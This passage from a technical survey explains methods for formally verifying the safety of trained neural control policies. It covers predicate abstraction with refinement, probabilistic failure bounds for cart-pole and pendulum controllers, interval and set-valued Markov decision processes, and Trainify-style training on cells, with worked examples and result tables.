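The predicates were supplied by hand, and each compared one variable with a threshold. Thresholds were gradually added until every state had its own block. With few predicates, the blocks were large and queries about the network were slow, but the number of blocks grew exponentially as predicates were added. The fastest runs often used an intermediate number of predicates.

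In Blocksworld, the method proved the policies safe once the predicates captured everything except the move costs. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of the 4,900 abstract start states safe. It could prove individual start states safe because the search continues after it reaches an unsafe block. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until every state had its own block, and by then the graph was no simpler than the closed loop.

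With enough predicates, verifying the policy could take less time than verifying the environment without it. The network makes each edge harder to test, but a fixed policy reaches far fewer blocks than the full set of available actions does.

### Enumeration and bounded search

Explicit enumeration, one of two simpler methods used for comparison, runs the policy from every start state and records every state it reaches. It handled each Racetrack policy in less than a second but ran out of memory on all the other problems.

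Bounded model checking uses a solver to check whether an unsafe run of a given length exists, then increases the length. Each check needs a copy of the network for every move. Within 12 hours, this method checked runs of up to 12 moves in Racetrack and at most 7 in the other problems. With the largest networks for the 8-puzzle and Transport, it could not finish checking even one move.

It was still good at finding short failures. It found unsafe runs of three moves for all three Racetrack networks, two moves for an 8-puzzle network and one move for two Transport networks. When it found none, however, it had ruled out only runs up to the length it checked, whereas a proof from the block graph covers runs of any length.

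### False alarms caused by the policy

A user picking predicates by hand would not know in advance which ones a proof needs. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). The verifier starts without predicates, so all states share one block. Whenever it finds an unsafe path in the graph, it tries to follow the same sequence of operators from a real start state. If it reaches an unsafe state and the policy picks the required action at every step, the policy is unsafe.

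Otherwise, the attempt can fail for two reasons. The environment may not allow the sequence to end in an unsafe state, which is the usual cause of false alarms in ordinary programs. Or the environment may allow it, but the policy picks a different action in one of the states reached.

The ten-state agent produces both. It starts at 0, states 7 and 8 are unsafe, and the policy picks up at 0 to 5 and down at 6 to 9. If the search always returns a shortest unsafe path, the refinement goes as follows:

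| Round | Blocks | Unsafe path in the graph | What really happens from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0–9} | no moves | 0 is safe |
| 2 | {0–6}, {7, 8}, {9} | up | reaches 2 |
| 3 | {0–4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}, {9} | up twice | reaches 4 |
| 4 | {0–2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}, {9} | up three times | reaches 6 |
| 5 | {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}, {9} | up four times | the policy picks down at 6 |
| 6 | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {7, 8}, {9} | none | the agent is safe |

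In the first four rounds, the false alarm comes from the environment's moves. The verifier removes it by tracing the unsafe condition backwards. A state is unsafe if x is 7 or 8. Before one upward move, x must have been 5 or 6, and before two, 3 or 4. The verifier adds these conditions as predicates so that the graph distinguishes the states that could lead to 7 or 8.

In round 5, this no longer helps, because the environment allows the run 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. The policy prevents it by picking down at 6. The graph still has an edge from {5, 6} to {7, 8}, because the policy picks up at 5 and moves to 7. State 5 is therefore the *witness* for the edge, but the run reaches state 6.

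*Witness splitting* adds a predicate that separates the two, here x > 5. The verifier also traces this predicate backwards, which gives x > 3 one move earlier and x > 1 two moves earlier. These predicates split the three remaining pairs of safe states. The search then visits only 0, 2, 4 and 6, and proves the agent safe.

This proof takes nine blocks, while the one based on even and odd numbers took five. A threshold on x can't express "x is even", so the predicates have to separate the even and odd states one by one.

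### Why the refinement ends

An alternative, *concretization exclusion*, separates the reached state from all other states instead of only from the witness. For every variable, it adds a threshold on each side of the state's value. Witness splitting adds at most one threshold per variable, and none for variables with the same value in both states. These smaller changes helped on harder problems. Witness splitting settled 20 of 27 cases, compared with 17 for concretization exclusion.

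In each round, the verifier follows only one possible run. If the policy deviates from that run, another run with the same actions might still be real. Checking all such runs at once would require a copy of the network for every step, as in bounded model checking. Vinzent and colleagues avoid this and prove that the method is still complete, meaning that after finitely many rounds it finds either a real unsafe run or a graph with no unsafe path.

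Each refinement separates at least two states that previously shared a block, which can happen only finitely often when the number of states is finite. In the worst case, each state ends up in its own block. The theorem therefore guarantees an answer eventually, but not within the available time or memory.

### What automatic refinement proved

The experiments used the earlier problems without Racetrack, plus a version of Blocksworld with four toy blocks. With witness splitting, the results were:

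| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 toy blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, 6 toy blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocksworld, 8 toy blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The quickest safety proof took 8.6 seconds and used 19 predicates. The slowest took 11.7 hours and used 128, although Vinzent and colleagues put the typical limit at around 80 predicates. In most runs, the environment caused more false alarms than the policy did, but in Transport the policy caused nearly all of them.

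The search order greatly affected how many cases the verifier could settle. At each step, it first explored the block whose predicates were most similar to those of an unsafe state. Without this rule, it settled only 13 of the 27 cases.

Vinzent and colleagues also gave the policies to nuXmv, a general model checker, by writing each network as ordinary constraints. None of its six algorithms proved any policy safe, although five of them can in principle. nuXmv did better on the six unsafe policies. For three of them, at least one nuXmv algorithm found the unsafe run faster than witness splitting did. For the three Transport policies, witness splitting was between 11 and 190 times faster than the best nuXmv algorithm.

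The comparison with nuXmv mainly shows the value of a specialized network solver, since nuXmv was not designed for neural networks. The more important result is that automatic refinement can prove policies safe for runs of any length. A general model checker may still be the better choice for finding short failures.

### Policies that are safe because they stop

Some of these proofs are less reassuring than they look, because the policies could pick unavailable actions, which ends the run. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) examined policies with a commonly used filter that makes the agent pick the available action with the highest score. In the 8-puzzle, a policy with 32 neurons per layer that ignored move costs was unsafe with this filter. It had been safe without the filter because it got stuck before reaching an unsafe state.

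The same experiment also changed the safety property so that runs ended once they reached the goal. This change can only remove unsafe runs, so it can't explain why the policy became unsafe.

The filter makes each edge harder to test. The policy picks an action only if every other action scores lower or is unavailable, and checking availability adds many either-or choices to the query. For one of the smallest Blocksworld policies, the time rose from 5 seconds to 8,550. A better encoding reduced it to 17 seconds, but the verifier still settled four fewer Blocksworld cases with the filter than without it.

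### Failure probability over unlimited time

If any move can go wrong by chance, it may be impossible to prove that a policy never fails. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) therefore checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state, over runs of any length, exceeds a given bound. The verifier assumes the worst start state and, if the chosen action has several operators, the worst operator.

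Each operator now has several random outcomes with known probabilities. The verifier records the combination of blocks that the outcomes lead to, and accepts it only if a single state in the original block produces all of it. This is more precise than the aircraft calculation by Katz, Julian, Strong and Kochenderfer, which picks the worst cell for each outcome separately.

A single unsafe path is usually not probable enough to exceed the bound, so the verifier collects paths until their probabilities total more than the bound. This creates a new kind of false alarm. Suppose a start block contains states A and B, and the bound is 0.5. The policy's action leads to block C with probability 0.3, to block D with probability 0.3, and otherwise to safety. A run from A reaches an unsafe state only through C, and a run from B only through D.

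In the graph, both paths start from the same block, so their probabilities add up to 0.6. Both paths are real, but a run starts from either A or B, and each of these states has only one of the paths. The probability of failure is therefore 0.3 from either state.

False alarms can therefore concern one path or a set of paths, and can come from the environment or the policy:

| | Caused by the environment | Caused by the policy |
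|---|---|---|
| One path | no sequence of available actions follows it | the policy picks a different action along the way |
| A set of paths | no start state has enough of them to exceed the bound | a start state has enough of them, but not under this policy |

The verifier runs the environment queries first because they don't involve the network. If a set of paths causes a false alarm, the verifier adds thresholds that separate the start states of different paths, such as A and B.

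The verifier last checks whether all the paths in one chosen set can begin at the same state under the policy. If they can't, it refines the graph and continues, even though a different set might still exceed the bound. It may therefore treat a real violation as a false alarm. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the method still ends with a correct answer, again because the number of states is finite.

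### Upper and lower bounds

Users don't have to guess a suitable bound. The method can also narrow down the highest failure probability from both sides:

1. The block graph gives an upper bound, because it contains every real run.
2. Unsafe paths that the verifier has confirmed from a common start state give a lower bound, because the policy really can fail in these ways.
3. The verifier tests a bound between the two and refines the graph when it finds a false alarm. It raises or lowers the tested bound in steps of 0.05, keeping the predicates it has already found.
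4. It stops when the upper and lower bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

If time runs out, the current bounds are still valid. The following results are for policies that ignore move costs and have no filter for unavailable actions:

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Highest failure probability | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 toy blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 |
| Blocksworld, 4 toy blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 |
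| Blocksworld, 4 toy blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| Blocksworld, 6 toy blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8-puzzle | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | stopped at the time or memory limit |

Vinzent and colleagues completed 16 of 32 cases, and in ten of those the failure probability was at least 0.95. Of the other 16, five ended with bounds less than 0.3 apart, but ten ended with bounds of 0.1 and 1, which barely narrow down the failure probability.

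The high probabilities do not contradict the earlier safety proofs, because Vinzent and colleagues had made the problems more dangerous. Toy blocks could now fall onto the table by chance, tiles could slip into forbidden positions, and a truck carrying more than one package could drop one.

Analyzing the false alarms was often the slowest part. In eight cases, the verifier collected more than 10,000 paths for a single alarm. The problem was worst for policies with the filter, where many unlikely paths each contributed a little to the total.

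Five probabilistic model checkers did much worse. Only Storm completed any case, and it took 180 seconds on a problem that the new method solved in under 80. Like nuXmv, these tools were not built for neural networks. Some could not represent the neurons' real-valued outputs, so they had to use rounded versions of the networks.

### Approximating a slanted boundary with boxes

Predicates can be any linear constraints, but witness splitting adds only thresholds on single variables. This can be inefficient when the policy's decision depends on several variables together. Suppose x and y range from 0 to 9, and the policy picks one action when x + y ≥ 10 and another otherwise. The single predicate x + y ≥ 10 separates the two action regions exactly. With only thresholds on x and y, the verifier needs all 18 to separate them, which puts each of the 100 states in its own block. A safety proof may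 not need to separate the regions everywhere, but each additional threshold can still split many blocks.

In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to place the thresholds better. Their method finds which variables affect the network's decision near the witness and splits only on those. They also tried different positions for the split between the witness and the state reached. No version was consistently fastest. On half of the 18 problems, random choices took at most about ten times as long as the best method. The researchers suspect that the problems were too small to show a clear difference.

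### Network size and the environment model

The networks are also small, and larger ones are harder to verify. The 2023 experiments included nine policies of each size. Witness splitting settled all nine policies with 16 neurons per layer, six with 32 and five with 64.

One way around this is to replace the network with an ensemble of decision trees, as Jain, Cascioli and colleagues did in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Each tree tests the state against a series of thresholds and returns a number, and an action's score is the sum over several trees. The rest of the method stays the same because it only needs a solver that can correctly test each edge. The trees learned to imitate neural policies, performed about as well on these problems, and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify.

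Jain and colleagues also included a robot navigation problem with real-valued variables. A safety proof is still valid for this problem, but the argument that refinement must end no longer applies because there are infinitely many states.

In every version, someone has to write down the environment's operators, and the proof covers only what those operators describe. The Racetrack model of Vinzent and colleagues checks for a collision only where the car ends each move, so a car that passed through a thin wall in one move would count as safe. Vinzent and colleagues chose not to model the whole path because doing so would have made the model much more complex.

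## Bounds on failure probability for cart-pole and pendulum controllers

Planning problems have finitely many states, so repeated refinement eventually gives an answer. A controller that balances a pole handles angles and speeds, which can take infinitely many values, and its motors may not always carry out its commands. For such controllers, Edoardo Bacci and David Parker calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

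The first experiments used two standard tasks. In *cart-pole*, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep the pole on top of it upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the *pendulum* task, the pole pivots around one end and the agent applies a force that rotates it, so the state is only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent fails if the pole leans too far to recover.

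### Actions that can fail

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) assumes that the policy picks one action in each state and that each action has one outcome. Randomness comes from a *fault model*, which lists, for each action the policy picks, the sequences of actions that may happen instead and their probabilities. For example, an action may have no effect, or it may "stick" and happen twice in one step.

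Faults can make a safe agent unsafe. Suppose that actions of the ten-state agent stick with probability 0.2, and that a repeat has no effect if the action is no longer available. The agent picks up at 4, which normally leads to 6. If the action sticks, the agent reaches the unsafe state 8. The probability of failure within two steps is then:

- 0.04 from state 0, because the action must stick at 0 and again at 4;
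- 0.16 from state 2, because the agent must move normally to 4 and then stick;
- 0.20 from state 4, because only the first step can fail.

The model checks for failure only at the end of each step. If the up action sticks at 5, the agent passes through the unsafe state 7 and ends at 9, which counts as safe.

A computer can calculate the exact failure probability for any one start state by following every branch, but it cannot do this for infinitely many start states.

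### Turning boxes into a Markov decision process

Bacci and Parker's algorithm, MOSAIC, starts with boxes that cover the start states and repeats three steps:

1. It uses branch and bound to split each box into parts in which the network always picks the same action.
2. For each part and each possible fault, it uses interval arithmetic to calculate a new box that contains every state the system could reach.
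3. It continues from the new boxes until it has covered k steps. It does not continue from a box that contains a failure state.

Ordinary branch and bound discards parts that cannot contain the lowest value. MOSAIC keeps them all because it has to determine the action in every state. It assumes that each part ends up with a single action. If a part still has several possible actions, a sound verifier must keep all of them, as in the aircraft searches.

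The boxes and their parts form a Markov decision process with an unusual kind of choice. The agent's actions are already fixed, so choosing a part of a box means choosing where in the box the system might be. Let B₁, B₂, … be the parts of box B, let aⱼ be the action in part Bⱼ, and let f(w | aⱼ) be the probability that the fault model turns aⱼ into the sequence w. If E(Bⱼ, w) is the box that results, the bound for k steps is

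V_k(B) = max over j of Σ_w f(w | aⱼ) × V_{k−1}(E(Bⱼ, w)).

A box that contains a failure state has the value 1, and any other box has the value 0 when no steps remain.

For the ten-state agent, the policy chooses "up" in every state of the set {0, 2, 4}. A normal move, with probability 0.8, leads to {2, 4, 6}. A sticking move, with probability 0.2, leads to {4, 6, 8}, which counts as a failure because it contains 8. In {2, 4, 6}, the policy chooses "up" at 2 and 4 and "down" at 6. The part {2, 4} can fail at the next step with probability 0.2 and {6} cannot, so the worst-case failure probability from {2, 4, 6} is 0.2. The two-step bound is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

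This is well above the true maximum of 0.20. The calculation allows the agent to be at 4 for both steps, although it always moves away from 4 after the first step. Splitting the set into {0}, {2} and {4} would give the exact probabilities.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The theorem states that if s is in B, the true probability of failure from s within k steps is at most V_k(B). The proof uses induction on k. With no steps left, the claim holds because a box containing a failed state has value 1.

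For more steps, suppose that s is in part Bⱼ. The policy picks aⱼ at s, so each fault has the same probability for s as for the whole part. The resulting state is in E(Bⱼ, w), and by assumption its failure probability is at most that box's value. The inequality still holds after weighting by the fault probabilities and summing. Taking the maximum over all parts cannot lower the bound.

These boxes may overlap, unlike the blocks of a partition, because the proof only requires each possible next state to lie in the corresponding next box.

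### Results for seven steps

Bacci and Parker trained networks with three layers of 64 neurons for both tasks, with actions that stuck 20% of the time. They then calculated bounds for up to seven steps:

| Task | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | about 160,000, or 225,000 after refinement | about 50 minutes |
| Cart-pole | about 75,000 | about 30 minutes |

Refinement split the start boxes whose bounds were too high and recalculated only the parts of the model that followed from them. On the pendulum, 50 rounds of refinement revealed new safe areas. One region of start states had a bound of zero, so no combination of faults could cause a failure within seven steps of starting there. For cart-pole, the bound was close to zero in large parts of the start space.

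Seven steps is very short compared with training episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The method also gives no lower bound, so a high upper bound may mean that the controller is dangerous or that the boxes are too large.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose their actions at random, for instance to be less predictable to an adversary. The network's scores z are usually turned into probabilities with the *softmax* formula,

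probability of action a = e^(z_a) / (sum of e^(z_b) over all actions b).

Every action then has a probability above zero in every state, so there are no single-action blocks, and a plain block graph would need edges for every action.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) reports that earlier work verified only the most probable action in each state. This shortcut can miss dangerous behavior, because a policy that pushes the pole the wrong way 10% of the time would look as if it never did.

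Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a lower and an upper probability for each action in each block. An action's probability usually varies within a block, unless the agent was trained to keep it constant there. A mixed-integer solver finds each action's lowest and highest scores in the block. Combining an action's highest score with the lowest scores of the others gives its upper probability, and combining its lowest score with their highest scores gives its lower probability.

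Suppose the score for left is between 1 and 2 and the score for right is between 0 and 1. The probability of left is then at least e/(e + e) = 0.5 and at most e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. The true probability always lies within these limits, but they can be wider than necessary. For example, if the score for left is 1 higher than the score for right everywhere in the block, the true probability is about 0.73 throughout.

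### Interval Markov decision processes

An *interval Markov decision process* gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. It has finitely many states, each with finitely many choices. For each choice and next state, the transition probability is either 0 or lies in an interval [l, u] with 0 < l ≤ u ≤ 1. The probabilities used for one move must lie within their intervals and add up to 1.

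In Bacci and Parker's version, the states are blocks and the choices are again parts of a block. If several actions lead from a part to the same next block, the method adds up the actions' lower limits and, separately, their upper limits.

The correctness theorem has the same form as before. The true probability of failing within k steps from a state is at most the highest value for its block, over all choices and all permitted probabilities. The published proof has a gap because it uses the upper limit of every interval at once, and these limits can add up to more than 1. Using the policy's own probabilities at that state easily closes the gap. They lie within the intervals and add up to 1, so the induction works as it did for faults.

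Here is a small example with two blocks, "steady" and "leaning":

| Block | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | probability 0.2 to 0.4, leads to leaning | probability 0.6 to 0.8, stays steady |
| Leaning | probability 0.3 to 0.5, the pole falls | probability 0.5 to 0.7, stays leaning |

Within one step, the pole can't fall from the steady block, and it falls from the leaning block with probability at most 0.5. For two steps, the bounds are:

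- steady: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.20;
- leaning: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Using both upper limits for the leaning block would give 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85, but the probabilities would add up to 1.2.

If a block has more than two possible successors, the solver first gives each its minimum probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor, up to its maximum, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.

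The bounds are conservative because they combine the worst probabilities from each block. For example, a run might start in a steady state where left has probability 0.3 and then reach a leaning state where left has probability 0.35. Its chance of failing within two steps is only 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105.

### Template polyhedra

Boxes don't capture relationships between variables, which can cause false alarms. For example, if a car is exactly 5 metres behind another, and the leading car's position is between 100 and 110 metres, then the following car is between 95 and 105 metres. A box with these limits includes an impossible state where the leading car is at 100 and the following car is at 105, which is a crash.

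A *template polyhedron* can also limit combinations of variables. It uses a fixed list of directions, called the template, and for each direction δ it records the highest value of the weighted sum δ · s over the states s in the set. In two dimensions, the directions x, −x, y and −y give a box. Adding x + y, x − y and their negatives gives an octagon. In the car example, the octagon keeps the difference between the positions at exactly 5 metres, so it excludes the crash.

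Bacci and Parker split a block until the gap between the lower and upper probability of every action is below a threshold φ. To choose each split, they:

1. sample 1,000 states in the block and run the policy on them;
2. find the action whose probability varies most;
3. look along each direction of the template for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones;
4. cut the block there, unless this would leave a very thin slice, in which case they move the cut.

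Before accepting a block, the verifier calculates its limits with the mixed-integer solver, so a poor sample can't make the final bound wrong.

### What the random policies achieved

The 2022 experiments included a modified pendulum task but not cart-pole. The other two tasks were bouncing ball, in which the agent hits a ball to keep it bouncing, and adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that travels at a constant 28 metres per second.

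Some runs saved work by merging each new block that lay entirely inside an earlier one into that earlier block. This is sound, because the larger block covers every state of the smaller one, but it can make the bound less precise. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Task | Steps | Shape | φ | Merging | Bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small start region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 0.0 | 1 |
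| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0.0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| | 7 | other template | 0.33 | yes | 0.47 | 70 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |
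| | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | no | 0.057 | 69 |

The step counts are typically the largest for which the analysis finished within three hours. Octagons often gave much better bounds than boxes in about the same time. The other cruise control template, whose directions were chosen to follow the policy's decision boundaries, did worse with merging. Bacci and Parker suspect that it produced large blocks that eventually overlapped with the unsafe states. On the pendulum, runs with smaller values of φ and runs with other shapes timed out.

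The zeros for the bouncing ball are less impressive than they seem. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so a failure probability of exactly zero would mean that no sequence of actions could cause a failure within 20 steps, and the result would hold for any policy. Or the true bound may be slightly above zero and rounded to zero in the table.

### Claims without a time limit

The cruise control task shows that a short time limit can exclude unavoidable crashes. The published start ranges include a gap of 3 metres and a speed of 32 metres per second, which is 4 metres per second faster than the car in front. The following car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it would need 8 metres to match the other car's speed. If it can start with both values at once, it will crash after about 0.8 seconds whatever the policy does. In that case, the bound of 0.031 can be correct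 only because the seven steps it covers end before the crash.

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) address this for deterministic policies. They use template polyhedra to enclose all reachable states in a safe set that the system never leaves. This also shows whether a policy keeps working beyond the length of its training episodes.

The method supports ReLU networks and several kinds of motion, including nonlinear motion. Bacci and colleagues describe it as the first to verify neural controllers over unlimited time, although Julian and Kochenderfer also produced such proofs for aircraft using forward search.

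Faults make it harder to give a guarantee with no time limit. If the chance of failure is 0.1% at every step, it is about 0.7% over seven steps but 63% over 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the run continues. Vinzent and colleagues calculated failure probabilities over unlimited time for planning policies, but those problems had finitely many states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* also avoids a time limit, but it queries the policy to build a Markov chain, which requires a manageable number of states.

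### Averages, intervals and opponents

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to represent a block whose states have different transition probabilities. The first averages the probabilities over the states. The second gives each next block an interval from the lowest probability to the highest. The third uses a game in which an opponent picks the state in the block.

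For example, a block might have two states, p and q, and three possible next blocks. The probability of eventual failure is 1 from the "unsafe" block, 0.5 from the "risky" block and 0 from the "safe" block.

| | To unsafe | To risky | To safe | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State p | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| State q | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.225 |
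| Intervals | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Opponent | p's or q's row | p's or q's row | p's or q's row | 0.20 to 0.25 |

The average is too low for p, so it isn't a sound upper bound, as with the ten-state agent. Intervals are sound but too wide, because their upper value of 0.30 comes from the probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which belong to neither state. The game gives the exact range here because the opponent has to pick one state's whole row. Over several steps, the game can still overestimate the failure probability, because the opponent may pick a new state in each block even if no run visits those states in turn.

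Schmidt and colleagues prove that the ranges computed with intervals and games always contain the true value, while averaging can give a value above or below it. In their counterexample, an agent can reach a target with probability at most 0.6. Averaging gives 0.5 when two states are merged and 1 when three are merged, because the agent can then repeat an action until it succeeds. In their experiments, games usually gave narrower ranges than intervals.

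Their models leave the agent's actions open, but a trained policy's actions are known when it is verified, so only the opponent has a choice. Bacci and Parker's model of faulty actions works almost the same way, but the opponent picks part of a box instead of a single state.

This difference also affects what "action-consistent" means. Schmidt and colleagues use it for blocks whose states have the same *available* actions, even if a policy picks different ones. In the ten-state system, {4, 6} is action-consistent because both actions are available at both states, although the policy picks up at 4 and down at 6. The single-action block {0–5} is not action-consistent, because down is available at only two of its states, 4 and 5.

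### Keeping known probabilities exact

Probability intervals discard information when the probabilities are known and only the exact destination is uncertain. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six regions and random noise that falls into one of five equally likely ranges. From region 1, the first range of noise leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6.

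Separate intervals for each region allow regions 1, 2 and 3 to have probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, which leaves nothing for the others. But the fifth range of noise always leads to region 5 or 6, so the combined probability of those two regions is at least 1/5. If regions 1 to 3 were unsafe, the intervals would give a failure bound of 1 for the next step. The correct worst case is 3/5, since only the first three ranges of noise can lead to regions 1 to 3.

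A *set-valued Markov decision process* avoids this error. It fixes the probability of each range of noise and lets an opponent pick the destination from the regions that range can reach. The aircraft calculation by Katz, Julian, Strong and Kochenderfer has the same structure.

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this method is sound and never less precise than intervals for the same regions and noise ranges. In a test with a fixed temperature controller for four rooms, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds fell from 0.150 to 0.021, but the total time rose from 1.9 to 7.4 minutes. In a vehicle task with two state variables and 5,626 regions, the gap fell from 0.048 to 0.020 and the time fell from 19.3 to 5.1 minutes.

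This works for faults and noise whose probabilities are constant within a block. A softmax policy's action probabilities usually change from state to state, so no single set of values holds for the whole block. Intervals can still cover them, but the blocks have to be small enough to keep the intervals narrow.

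## Agents built so that each cell has one action

Verifiers spend much of their time working out which actions a trained network takes in a box of states. An engineer who controls the training can avoid this work by giving the network only the cell that the system is in, not the exact state. The network then outputs the same action everywhere in the cell, whatever it has learned, so running it once per cell is enough to find that action.

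Bak and Tran also gave each cell one action, by rounding the inputs of aircraft networks that were already trained. An agent that trains on cells from the start can also learn to cope with the rounding.

### Replacing the state with its cell

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the range of each variable into intervals of equal width, so the cells are boxes. One of its tasks is *mountain car*, in which a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to climb the hill on the right. The state is the car's position and velocity. If the car is at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01, the network receives the limits of the cell, which are 0 and 0.2 for the position and 0 and 0.02 for the velocity.

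The network therefore needs twice as many inputs as usual. The rest of the training stays the same. The action moves the car from its exact position, the agent receives its reward, and a standard algorithm adjusts the network. Jin and colleagues added the extra step to three such algorithms.

### One action, several next cells

Knowing the action in a cell does not settle where the system goes next. *Trainify*, a later paper from the same group, gives the motion of the car. In one step with a force of 0.001 to the right, position p and velocity v become

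p′ = p + v and v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p).

From the cell with p between 0 and 0.2 and v between 0 and 0.02, the next position is between 0 and 0.22 and the next velocity is between about −0.0015 and 0.0189. This box overlaps four cells because it crosses the limits at p = 0.2 and v = 0. The graph needs an edge from the starting cell to each of these four cells.

The verifier builds the rest of the graph in the same way. This is similar to the forward search for aircraft, except that the verifier runs the network only once per cell. The box may be larger than the true set of next states, so the verifier still over-approximates the motion, but not the network. The earlier induction argument then applies unchanged.

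The proof depends on the box being large enough. The example in *Trainify* gives the next velocity as −0.0035 to 0.0165, but a car at p = 0.2 and v = 0.02 has a next velocity of 0.0189, which is outside that range. This is probably an error in the text, and it doesn't matter with cells this large, but with smaller cells such an error could leave an edge out of the graph. Trainify calculates its boxes with SciPy, a general numerical library. Many numerical optimizers can stop at a local maximum that is below the true maximum, so a strict proof needs a method with guaranteed bounds, such as interval arithmetic.

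### What the first cell graphs proved

Jin and colleagues verified four agents, with a limit of 10 million cells:

| Task | Property | Cells searched | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | stays within 90 degrees of upright | 1,100 | 2 seconds | proved |
| Mountain car | eventually reaches position 0.5 | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | proved |
| Cart-pole | cart and pole stay within limits | 10 million | 4.1 hours | stopped at the limit |
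| Four cars in a row | no collisions | 10 million | 6.0 hours | stopped at the limit |

Jin and colleagues count the last two as partly verified. The search visits cells in order of their distance from the start, so it rules out failures up to some number of steps. It doesn't prove anything about longer runs, because the set of reached cells was still growing.

The start regions were also tiny. The pendulum started almost upright and almost still, and the car started at rest between −0.5001 and −0.5. The full grid for mountain car has about 25 billion cells, so a search of 1.3 million cells was possible only because runs from this start region stay in a small part of the grid.

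The mountain car property is harder to prove than a safety property because it requires the car to reach the goal. As with the traffic light, a single loop before the goal makes the proof fail. The cell in the example has such a loop, an edge to itself, because a car at position 0.1 with velocity 0.01 is still in the same cell one step later. The agent in the table used cells only 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 in velocity.

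Small changes to a property can also affect whether the proof succeeds. In a separate cart-pole experiment, the proof failed when the pole had to stay within 0.209 radians of upright. With the same cells and a limit of 0.22 radians, it succeeded after about 510,000 cells and 13 minutes. The search cannot determine whether the failure at 0.209 is a real violation or a false alarm.

### Changing the agent instead of the partition

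The ten-state system shows why training on cells can make a proof easier. The original agent chose "up" in states 0 to 5 and "down" in states 6 to 9, and its safety proof relied on separating even numbers from odd ones.

Suppose an engineer trains a new agent to choose one action for each of the cells {0–3}, {4–6}, {7, 8} and {9}. It can't copy the old policy, which picks different actions at 4 and 6. If it learns to choose "up" in {0–3} and "down" in {4–6}, then {0–3} leads to itself and to {4–6}, and {4–6} leads back to {0–3}. Neither cell leads to {7, 8}, so the new agent is safe when it starts in any state from 0 to 6, including the odd states from which the old agent failed.

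Giving each cell one action may reduce the agent's reward. If the agent earns a point whenever it visits 6, the new agent earns nothing when starting from 0, because it repeats 0, 2, 4 forever. To visit 6 repeatedly and stay safe, it would have to go up at 4 and down at 6, which is impossible while they share a cell. If {4–6} is split into {4}, {5} and {6}, the agent can go up at 4 and down at 5 and 6, which earns the points and is still provably safe from 0 to 6.

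### The Trainify loop

A person chose the cells in the ten-state example, knowing which split would help. In 2022, Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, automated the choice by alternating between training and verification:

1. Divide the state space into coarse cells.
2. Train the agent on these cells.
3. Build the cell graph and check every required property with a model checker.
4. Stop if all the properties hold.
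5. Otherwise, split the cells in which a property fails, and return to step 2 with the smaller cells.

The same network can continue training after a split because its input is a cell's limits rather than a cell number. A search tree keeps track of which cell contains each state, since the cells no longer have equal sizes.

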